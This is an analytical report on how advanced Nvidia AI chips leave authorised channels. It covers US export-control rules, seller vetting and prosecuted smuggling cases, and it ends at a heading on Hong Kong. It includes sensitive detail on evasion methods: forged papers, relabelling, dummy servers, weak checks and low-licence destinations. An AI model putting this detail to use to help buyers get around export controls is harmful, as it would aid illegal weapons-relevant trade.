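# Grey-market AI chips: how many can reach restricted and poorly governed places

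## What are the chips in question, and who may not buy them?

AI accelerators are computer chips that do the arithmetic needed to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia, a company in California, designs most of those on the world market, including the well-known H100 and B200. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the more powerful ones to China, and it has since extended the requirement to several dozen other countries. A trade has also grown up outside the makers' authorised channels. Some of it is ordinary reselling, but some moves chips through shell companies (firms with little business of their own, which hide the real buyer) and third countries to people who may not lawfully have them.

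Most of the known traffic goes to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a statistical estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts the computing power smuggled there by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. There is far less evidence about places where no government has effective control, and buyers there may face quite different obstacles from those in Shenzhen.

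### Chips, servers and racks

The fastest accelerators are rarely sold one at a time. The H100, in its usual data-centre form, is a module that sits on a board with seven others. Server builders such as Super Micro and Dell put that board into a steel case with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The finished eight-chip server weighs around 130 kilograms, and most diverted accelerators are shipped inside such servers. A buyer who wants 1,000 chips needs 125 servers.

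Nvidia's newer designs also come as rack-scale systems, which are cabinets sold as one machine. A typical cabinet has 72 accelerators and liquid cooling, and weighs well over a tonne. Fourteen cabinets hold roughly 1,000 chips.

A B200 computes far faster than an H100, so counting chips can mislead. Analysts therefore convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI bases the unit on dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication rather than skipping zeros, a shortcut that lets makers advertise twice the speed. In Epoch AI's tables, an A100, the generation before the H100, is about 0.3 of an H100-equivalent and a B200 is about 2.5. So 125 servers holding 1,000 B200s count as about 2,500 H100-equivalents, and matching 1,000 H100s takes more than 3,000 A100s. The unit does not measure memory,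 so the H200, which calculates no faster than the H100, counts as one even though its larger memory makes it better for big models.

Here, a "current accelerator" means a data-centre chip from the newest generation on general sale or the one before it. At the end of 2026, the B200 and B300 qualify on any reading of this definition. The case for including the H100 and H200 weakens as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches customers.

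Buyers' lots (the chips one buyer obtains in an order or a linked series of orders) differ by factors of a thousand, so it helps to sort them by order of magnitude:

| Size of lot | Chips | Eight-chip servers | 72-chip racks | H100-equivalents, if all are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tens | 10–99 | 2–13 | 1–2 | 25–250 |
| Hundreds | 100–999 | 13–125 | 2–14 | 250–2,500 |
| Thousands | 1,000–9,999 | 125–1,250 | 14–139 | 2,500–25,000 |
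| Tens of thousands | 10,000 and up | 1,250 and up | 139 and up | 25,000 and up |

A dozen servers weigh about a tonne and a half before packing, which is a couple of van loads. The 125 servers needed to hold 1,000 chips weigh about 16 tonnes. For 10,000 chips, the equipment weighs more than 160 tonnes, and every piece has a serial number.

### How the US controls developed

Under American export law, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, lists the items it controls, and sellers have to work out whether they need a licence. The rules still apply after the goods leave the United States. If a Malaysian company sends an H100 server on to China, that is a "reexport", and if it gives the server to another firm in Malaysia, that is a "transfer (in-country)".

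BIS brought advanced accelerators into this system on 7 October 2022. The rule was aimed at China and covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). It tested chips on both their calculating speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could lawfully be sold in China for about a year.

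The October 2023 rule closed that route by dropping the link-speed test. That left mainly a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's figures, the server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,979 times 8). The main control on data-centre chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 only just exceeds. It also covers some slower chips that pack enough speed into a small area of silicon.

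At the same time, BIS extended the chip requirement to more countries. BIS classifies countries in its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, where Group D lists the countries of concern. The group has five columns: D:1 for national security, D:2 for nuclear matters, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. A country can appear in several. Since 2023, the requirement has applied to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except for a few partners that are also in a favoured group. Taiwan is in Group D only for chemical and biological reasons, so the requirement does not apply to it.

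A licence can also depend on who the customer is. The 2023 rule covered companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau even when they operate elsewhere, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Nairobi needs a licence even if a Kenyan company there does not. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the October 2023 round added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all.

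In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It would have required a licence for advanced accelerators almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes Tier 3 as Macau and the D:5 countries, and Tier 2 as every country outside the other two tiers, which included both Switzerland and Mali. Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double it by giving certain assurances to the US government.

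The rule never applied in practice, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. But the administration left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which older requirements still applied. They were unsure, for example, about the 2023 license requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS settled that question with guidance on 31 May 2026. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) interprets this guidance as confirming that the requirement had stayed in full force.

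These rules are not a complete ban, because BIS can grant licences. It publishes its starting position for each class of application, and in January 2026 BIS (2026) relaxed that position for China and Macau. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200, moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the applicant meets certain conditions. The B200 is too fast to qualify. A Chinese buyer can therefore apply for a licence for H200s, but still has to get the most sought-after chips some other way.

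### The rule of November 2026

The controls now in force date from 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it binds at once while the agency takes public comments. (BIS writes "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence", following an executive order. The chips are the same.)

It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and restored the older, list-based requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters again need licences for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it considers that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which means sending chips to a user or place other than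 the one declared to the seller or the authorities. This concern about where chips might go next is different from the concern about Russia or Iran.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is American, are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries as long as the exporter files certain reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company there has to wait for one. Singapore's ministries told the press that they were consulting affected companies. They also said that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports.

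The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a move to a less favourable country group. A country that needs no licence today could need one if large numbers of chips began to go missing there.

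The rule's main change concerns renting. Until November, a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one abroad over the internet. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. Now a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

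That threshold is easier to grasp in chips. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Perkins Coie's conversion for the old country quotas, 790 million TPP for roughly 50,000 high-end chips, leads to the same figure per chip. Because newer chips are faster, it takes fewer of them:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips that reach 12,000,000 TPP | Eight-chip servers |
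|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 0.3 | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 1 | about 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 2.5 | about 300 | about 38 |

The US licence threshold for renting capacity to Chinese companies is therefore now in the upper hundreds of H100s. Splitting the capacity between buildings does not necessarily keep an operator below the threshold, since Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance workloads as one system. Operators who already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in online shops and posts on social media, are exempt.

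The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to computing power supplied to certain customers. It does not permit anyone to buy chips up to that amount, or affect whether chips may enter a given country. The destination requirement has no comparable minimum, so even one H100 bound for Russia needs a licence. Renting computing power was the lawful alternative to smuggling chips, so by restricting it, BIS may have increased some buyers' interest in having the hardware itself.

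### Restricted is not the same as poorly governed

A restricted destination is a country to which advanced accelerators may not go without a US licence. A poorly governed territory is an area where no authority is both able and willing to enforce laws on imports and business. Some places fit only the first definition and others only the second. Somalia and Libya fit both, which may be why people often confuse the two.

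| | An authority can and will enforce import and business law | No authority both can and will do so, in all or part of the country |
|---|---|---|
| **US licence necessary for the destination** | China, Russia, Vietnam, Singapore, Malaysia | Somalia, Sudan, Libya, Yemen, Haiti, eastern Congo (Democratic Republic), Burma's borderlands |
| **Apparently no licence necessary for the destination** | Germany, Japan, India, Kenya | Parts of Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and north-eastern Nigeria |

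Most of the countries that come to mind as failed or failing states are in Group D, usually because of an arms embargo. BIS's August 2026 country list includes Afghanistan, Burma, Haiti, Libya, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen in that group. Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso, Chad and Nigeria are neither in Group D nor among the five countries added in November. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, an H100 server shipped to Mali appears to need no licence based on its destination. This is an inference from the lists, and a cautious exporter would want BIS to confirm it.

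Even if the inference holds, other controls apply in Mali as they do elsewhere. A Chinese company's subsidiary there still needs a licence, as does a data centre in Bamako that sells Chinese customers computing power above the threshold. The US Treasury separately forbids dealings with people and organisations under its terrorism sanctions, including several of the armed groups that hold territory in the Sahel, Somalia and Yemen. Any gap in the rules would therefore help only an operator who has no link to any of these and works where the state is weak. That operator may have more trouble finding a supplier willing to sell than with the law.

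The classification also goes by country, although governance varies between provinces. Somaliland has run its own customs and police for decades but has no separate entry on the BIS list, so a seller has to treat it as part of Somalia. In Nigeria, the more weakly governed villages around Lake Chad fall under the same rule as the commercial districts of Lagos.

A country can change export-control groups and still face restrictions on chips. BIS's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) records that Cambodia left the arms-embargo column on 3 February 2026, after the State Department had lifted its embargo. Geopolitechs' *Cambodia being removed from EAR Group D:5 and the Geopolitics in it* notes that Cambodia is still in D:1 and so remains a restricted destination for accelerators. In July the United Arab Emirates left Group D entirely for a favoured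 group, but BIS kept the chip requirement by naming the country in the regulation. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that a transaction is exempt only if the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

### Grey-market sale and smuggling

The grey market consists of sales outside the maker's authorised channels, and much of it is legal. For example, a dealer in Frankfurt might buy 20 H100 servers from a bankrupt start-up and sell them to a company in Kenya. Nvidia has not approved the sale and may decline to service the machines, but the sale breaks no export rule. If the dealer writes "Kenya" on the papers but ships the servers to Russia, that is diversion, and it is also smuggling because the shipment breaks export law.

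Many shipments are legal for part of the journey. A server can leave Taiwan for Malaysia under a valid licence, change owners twice and become contraband only when someone drives or flies it towards China. A buyer who finds a chip on sale may not know when, or whether, the law was broken, so "smuggled" is an awkward word for it.

Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China. US law claims authority over such sales as transfers within China, but Chinese officials have no reason to enforce it and US prosecutors can do little about a seller who never leaves the country. Dealers can therefore look for customers fairly openly, which allowed journalists to count them and Epoch AI to base one of its two estimates on the number of sellers. The people at legal risk are mostly those outside China who buy the servers, sign the declarations and arrange the freight.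 A smuggler supplying a territory without working courts or customs would depend on the same kind of people, operating in places where courts and customs do work.

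## How do chips leave the official supply chain?

An accelerator usually changes hands several times before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. It sells some directly to the organisations that will use them, but many go to server builders. The builders sell the finished servers either to end users or to wholesalers, known as distributors. Distributors rarely deal with end users and instead sell to resellers, which find the final customer.

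Only a few distributors matter, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The resellers are far more numerous, and most are small firms scattered around the world. (This picture comes from Grunewald's earlier article, *How banned AI chips end up in China*.)

Nvidia has told investors in recent years that large cloud companies account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. These companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, run the servers themselves and have little reason to pass them on. The other half comes from buyers including internet companies, smaller cloud firms, governments, universities and ordinary businesses. Resellers do much of their trade with the smaller of these buyers. Nvidia does not publish how much of its output passes through each kind of intermediary, so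 the share that ends up with small resellers is uncertain, but even a few per cent of Nvidia's sales would be a very large number of chips.

### What sellers check, and whom

Each seller in the chain mainly vets its own customer. Nvidia vets the server builder, the server builder vets the distributor, and the distributor vets the reseller. Often only the reseller deals with the organisation that says it will run the machines.

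The checks are fairly standard. BIS encourages sellers to check customers' names against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines US lists of restricted people and companies, including the Entity List. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* adds that sellers should research unfamiliar customers and look more closely at resellers, distributors and new customers who suddenly place large orders for sophisticated equipment. A seller may also ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what. Occasionally the seller or BIS visits the site.

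Avellar and Grunewald rate how well several of these checks work:

| Check | What it involves | Main weakness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity ("know your customer") | Researching the buyer's owners, business and history | Says nothing about what the buyer does after the sale | Medium |
| Declared use against line of business | Asking whether such a company would need such chips | A front company can claim a plausible business | Low |
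| Export documents | Comparing licences, invoices, waybills and end-user statements | Buyers can forge them | Low |
| On-site inspection | Counting machines and reading serial numbers | Expensive, and smugglers can stage the scene | High |

The "medium" rating in the first row applies to a thorough check, in which software searches corporate filings for hidden owners. Only screening names against a list is much weaker, because a company registered last month will not be on any list.

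Most of the cheap checks also rely on the customer, who has the most reason to lie, for the certificate, the company profile and the delivery address. A site visit is harder to fake, because somebody has to show the inspector a room full of servers, but it can still fail. When the Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* relays a report by the news site The Information in which five people involved in smuggling said they had got past Super Micro's recent inspections. In a later case, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers.

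In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had drawn up a "white list" of approved buyers in Asia and more than halved the number of authorised customers there. The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports* says that the extra scrutiny covered Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that small cloud companies which rent out accelerators fared especially badly in the first review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, Nvidia's staff visited data centres, checked contracts and interviewed end users.

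This does not show that half of Nvidia's Asian customers were smugglers. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and the companies that failed can reapply. The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list* points out that an honest Malaysian or Singaporean firm may have dropped off the list because of a shareholder it could not easily explain, and that Nvidia has not published the criteria for getting back on. But if the report is right, Nvidia had been selling for years to many companies that could not pass a visit and an interview. US officials were apparently still dissatisfied in the autumn. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that they had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence.

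### The "knowledge" standard

The law does not require a seller to track each chip to its final owner. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller resells the chips, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended to divert them.

The export regulations define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", as quoted in FinIntegrity's commentary on BIS guidance. Investigators can infer that awareness from a person's behavior, for example if they consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning more.

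The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells companies how to act under this standard. A seller should first look for "red flags", signs that the goods may be going somewhere other than the declared destination. If there are none, the seller may rely on what the customer says and repeat it in the export papers; otherwise, it must make enquiries. A company may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to stop customers from talking about where the goods will go.

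Much therefore depends on what a reasonable seller would find suspicious. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for accelerators. For example, sellers should ask whether a customer's data centre has the power, cooling and floor space for the machines on order. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* lists others, including customers with no relevant business history, routes through well-known transshipment hubs, and payments from companies not named in the shipping documents.

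An order for 125 servers with a delivery address in Mogadishu would raise several of these flags. A buyer there would have a much better chance ordering through a front company in a country where large data centres are common, as buyers in China have done.

Politicians and Nvidia disagree about how far up the chain responsibility should go. In a March 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, senators argued that Nvidia's due diligence duties "cannot be waived or outsourced". They wrote that if the company could not stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting its chips, it was very unlikely to be able to police direct sales to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May that "we insist our partners are compliant". The senators are right that Nvidia cannot sign away its duty to follow up a red flag, but that duty applies only to what Nvidia knows or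 avoids knowing. A reseller two sales further down does not normally send Nvidia its customer's bank details, so making Nvidia answer for every later sale would require a different rule.

### Resellers outside the United States

Under US export law, a reseller in Kuala Lumpur is as liable as one in California, a principle US officials summarise as "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without anyone's permission. But to imprison someone abroad, the Justice Department has to obtain an indictment and then wait for the suspect to travel or for another government to hand them over. Avellar and Grunewald add that even tracing the chips may be impractical once a foreign company owns them, since investigators would need that company's records and perhaps access to its premises.

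According to S&P Global (2023), the maximum civil penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison. These penalties matter much more to Dell, which has American assets and a long-term business to protect, than to a two-person reseller with no American assets, whose owners don't plan to visit the United States and can close the company after one profitable deal.

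A foreign reseller has little to fear from US law alone, but it may have a good deal to fear from its own government if that government decides to act. Tom's Hardware reports that authorities in Singapore seized a $42 million mansion linked to alleged chip smugglers, and that authorities in Taiwan raided the offices of Super Micro and two of its supply-chain partners.

### The pattern in the US cases

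Prosecutors have described a similar scheme in several cases since 2025. A company with little real business orders the servers or chips. Its owners provide papers showing an acceptable end user, in the United States or in a country to which exports need no licence. Somebody changes the labels or describes the cargo as ordinary goods, and a regular freight company ships it, often through a third country. The money tends to come from China.

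| Case | Who placed the orders | Declared customer or recipient | Route or disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions (charges in August 2025) | A California company | Freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Through those forwarders to China |
| Janford Realtor (charges in November 2025) | A Florida property company | End users in Malaysia and Thailand | Through intermediaries to China |
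| Operation Gatekeeper (announcement in December 2025) | Hao Global, a Houston company, and other buyers | Customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand | New labels in US warehouses, then export as computer parts |
| Super Micro insiders (charges in March 2026) | A company in Southeast Asia | The same company | Unmarked boxes, then onward to China |

In the Gatekeeper investigation, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Everything else below about the four cases comes from charges that prosecutors would still have to prove in court.

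The Gatekeeper papers give the fullest description of how shipments were disguised. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others falsified shipping documents to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. A separate complaint accuses Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, of having workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist. Morrison Foerster reports that the export papers described the accelerators as "adapters", "adapter modules" and "contactor controllers".

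In another part of the Gatekeeper case, the complaint against Benlin Yuan says that he found people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Yuan ran a Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. After federal officers detained one consignment, he allegedly helped devise a story to get it released. The Justice Department says that the chips in the wider scheme went to mainland China, Hong Kong "and other destinations", but does not name the others.

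In the Florida case, the front was Janford Realtor, which Fortune (2026) describes as a fake property company in Tampa. The defendants allegedly wrote sham contracts to make it look as if buyers in Malaysia and Thailand had ordered the chips. Janford's supposed business had nothing to do with chips, so a quick check should have prompted questions. This suggests that at least one seller either did not check or accepted a poor answer.

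ALX Solutions is an even clearer example of missed warning signs. Its founders set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. They allegedly classified the accelerators as EAR99, the category for low-technology goods that rarely need a licence, and named freight forwarders as the final recipients, although forwarders send goods on to others. Payments came from companies that were not due to receive anything. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore, yet the alleged exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025.

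The Super Micro case is different because it involves people on the seller's side. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a co-founder of Super Micro and a manager in its Taiwan office helped the Southeast Asian buyer prepare false records for Super Micro's compliance team.

### Freight forwarders and the Apex inquiry

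A freight forwarder books space on aircraft, ships and lorries for other companies and usually handles the customs papers. In the United States it can also file the electronic export declaration for the exporter. It works from the customer's description of the goods and normally has no reason to open a sealed server crate.

In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the US government was investigating Apex Logistics, a large Singapore-based freight forwarder, over its suspected role in supplying AI chips to China. *S’pore-based Apex Logistics ‘fully cooperating’ in US probe into alleged smuggling* (Liang, 2026) summarizes the report and includes the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry could lead to the first action against a transport company for taking part in the illegal chip trade.

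The suspected route took servers from Taiwan to the United States, then to an Asian country other than China, and then to Hong Kong, from where drivers took them over the border to the mainland. Investigators are focusing on the shipments from the United States to Southeast Asia. The detour through the United States fits the Gatekeeper allegations that buyers passed off some of the goods as meant for American customers. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so the false export declaration comes later and from somebody other than the server builder.

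According to the same sources, Super Micro had assembled the servers but had no direct dealings with Apex. The forwarder was working for the customers who had bought them. This arrangement is normal in the trade, so a server builder may not know where its machines go after they leave the warehouse.

Apex says it is cooperating fully. It told Bloomberg that US officials were interested in "a small number of shipments" from 2024, which may have included equipment that somebody later forwarded to prohibited places. Its Swiss owner, Kuehne+Nagel, called the matter an isolated part of a wider investigation and said the authorities had not contacted Kuehne+Nagel itself. None of this shows that Apex knew what was in the crates or where they would end up.

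Even so, 1,000 chips in their servers are a small job for a company of Apex's size, which its website ranks as the top airfreight forwarder in China in 2025. The load is about 16 tonnes, and a large cargo aircraft carries more than 100. Smugglers who can produce convincing papers can use ordinary air freight, at least as far as the last well-run airport. A few days before the Bloomberg report, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the country would not let itself become a conduit for illegal trade, but that it could not trace the whole supply chain behind every product passing through.

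BIS anticipated the problem. S&P Global reported in September 2023 that Matthew Axelrod, then the agency's head of export enforcement, had promised freight forwarders more guidance on cargo that might contain banned components. The policy at the time also gave forwarders an incentive to report competitors they suspected of carrying illegal shipments.

### Where the smugglers bought

The American cases give only weak support for blaming mostly obscure resellers in Southeast Asia, because the chips were bought from two of the world's largest server builders, which have compliance departments and a lot to lose. The Wire China reports that Hsu used Hao Global to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from Lenovo, which has headquarters in both Beijing and North Carolina. The Southeast Asian company in the insider case bought from Super Micro. It allegedly got past Super Micro's compliance department with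 help from inside the company, false records and dummy servers. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that people had long suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, whereas the Houston scheme ran through the United States, "where law enforcement is much more active".

Anyone who wants many chips has good reason to buy from a large server builder, because only a company near the top of the supply chain can supply hundreds of identical servers to a single customer. A small reseller may be able to find a dozen. If the larger lots leave the official supply chain this way, looking like a real data-centre company matters more for a buyer than having contacts among dealers.

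But prosecutions are a skewed sample of smuggling. American investigators can subpoena an American bank, search a warehouse in New York and arrest a businessman in Virginia. If a reseller in Malaysia buys from a distributor in Singapore and sells to a customer in Shenzhen, there may be no American witness, warehouse or bank account, and perhaps no case. The US record therefore tends to overstate how often smugglers buy from American companies or ship through American airports. It also depends on which cases officials choose to pursue. In December 2026, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reported insiders' claims that Commerce Department leaders had obstructed chip-smuggling investigations, and that some of the department's investigators had turned to the FBI instead.

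Researchers can see part of the foreign trade through Chinese records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with company data and trade data from Southeast Asia. It identified three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions.

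## How large were the lots in the documented cases?

The documented cases range from six chips to several thousand, though most case papers give a sum of money or a number of servers rather than a chip count. The conversions below assume eight chips to a server. Figures for orders can overstate deliveries, because some smugglers never received most of what they ordered. Alan Hao Hsu, the Houston businessman in Operation Gatekeeper, admitted his purchases in a plea agreement, but most of the other figures come from accusations not yet tested in court.

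### Six chips to a few hundred

A Chinese student accepted $600 to carry six Nvidia chips through customs in Singapore. Semafor, summarising a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the chips were worth tens of thousands of dollars each, so the fee was at most 1 per cent of their total value. A courier like this can carry loose chips but not a 130-kilogram server, and at six chips per trip would need 167 trips to deliver 1,000.

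Chinese procurement records show purchases on a slightly larger scale. C4ADS found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for a total of $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were a small part of contracts worth millions of dollars, which may have made them harder to notice.

C4ADS also searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 per shipment, a little less than the $300,000 Semafor gives for a smuggled eight-chip server. The typical shipment was therefore probably about one server, and all 50 may have held 350 to 450 chips.

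C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips that the documents named. Such trade data can reveal a shipment only if the customs form has a recognisable description of the goods. It would miss the Gatekeeper chips, which were allegedly shipped as "adapters".

The Tampa case involved a single network, the people behind the sham property company Janford Realtor. According to *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025), they allegedly sent 400 A100s from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand, in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 was already an old design, and 400 of them have only about as much computing power as 120 H100s or 50 B200s.

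The defendants then allegedly tried to send newer hardware in two shipments, one of 10 Hewlett Packard Enterprise machines containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. Law enforcement disrupted both. If each machine held eight chips, the two shipments contained 130 chips, with slightly more combined computing power than the 400 that had got through.

One of the accused, Brian Raymond, ran an Alabama distributor. Prosecutors say that it was licensed to sell Nvidia's chips and that he supplied chips for the scheme. If so, even a fairly small American dealer could contribute to lots of this size.

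The Keelung case in Taiwan is more relevant to a buyer who wants current accelerators. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors there indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. That would be 592 of 1,040 chips. A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, so the 592 chips amount to nearly 1,500 H100-equivalents, or 12 times the computing power of Janford's 400 A100s.

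Server builders began shipping B300 machines in volume only in the second half of 2025. If the allegation is true, the group obtained and moved hundreds of Nvidia's newest chips within about a year of their release. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes a five-part strategy for exploiting and avoiding customs controls. Taiwan has a capable customs service and builds a large share of the world's AI servers, so the case is evidence that smugglers can get such chips out of a well-governed place.

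### An order for 750 servers that came to nothing

The size of an order can be very misleading, as in a federal case in Georgia. The US Department of Justice says that three people began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers from a California company in the name of businesses in Thailand and send them to China. In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips, which would mean up to 4,800 accelerators.

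The buyer signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the price, according to The Washington Times (2026). But the purchases seem to have fallen through by February 2024. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro had tipped off federal investigators. There is no sign that any of the 600 controlled servers reached China, so this case, reported at $170 million, does not add to the count of chips delivered.

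### Operation Gatekeeper: 7,000 chips on order

Hsu's plea agreement contains the best breakdown of a large order. The Wire China reports that he first agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million. That is about $23,000 a chip, and the individual purchases were at similar prices.

The first was in October 2024, when Hsu's company, Hao Global, bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Each baseboard holds up to eight chips inside a server, so the lot contained up to 480 chips. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In November, an international courier collected the goods in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

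The next order was five times as large, at 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, for $55.6 million. Hsu now named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three parts, starting with 32 baseboards holding up to 256 chips. BIS agents detained that first batch in February 2025, when Hsu tried to export it through Atlanta.

The group then switched to the relabelling warehouses around New York. Investigators found five instances of Nvidia chips going there. They say the disguised goods went to Canada and probably on to China. Some of the chips came from a second supplier, in Massachusetts.

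In May 2025, BIS agents acting on information quietly removed pallets of chips from a New Jersey warehouse. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. A person linked to the Hong Kong buyer offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom, and the money arrived after a team inspected the goods. When three lorries came to collect the chips, the agents detained the shipment.

The first lot of up to 480 chips reached Hong Kong. The sizes of the shipments to Canada are unknown, but the payments give a rough upper limit on the total. Hsu and Hao Global received a little over $50 million from China, which would buy about 2,200 chips at Hsu's prices. Some of the group's chips ended up with the US government, which says it seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash during the wider operation. It is therefore plausible that between 480 and 2,000 chips got through, and very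 unlikely that the number was close to 7,000.

Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, the men accused over the relabelling and the inspection, pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in early 2026. Lenovo says Hsu lied to it about his identity and paperwork, and The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling.

### Why so much goes through Hong Kong

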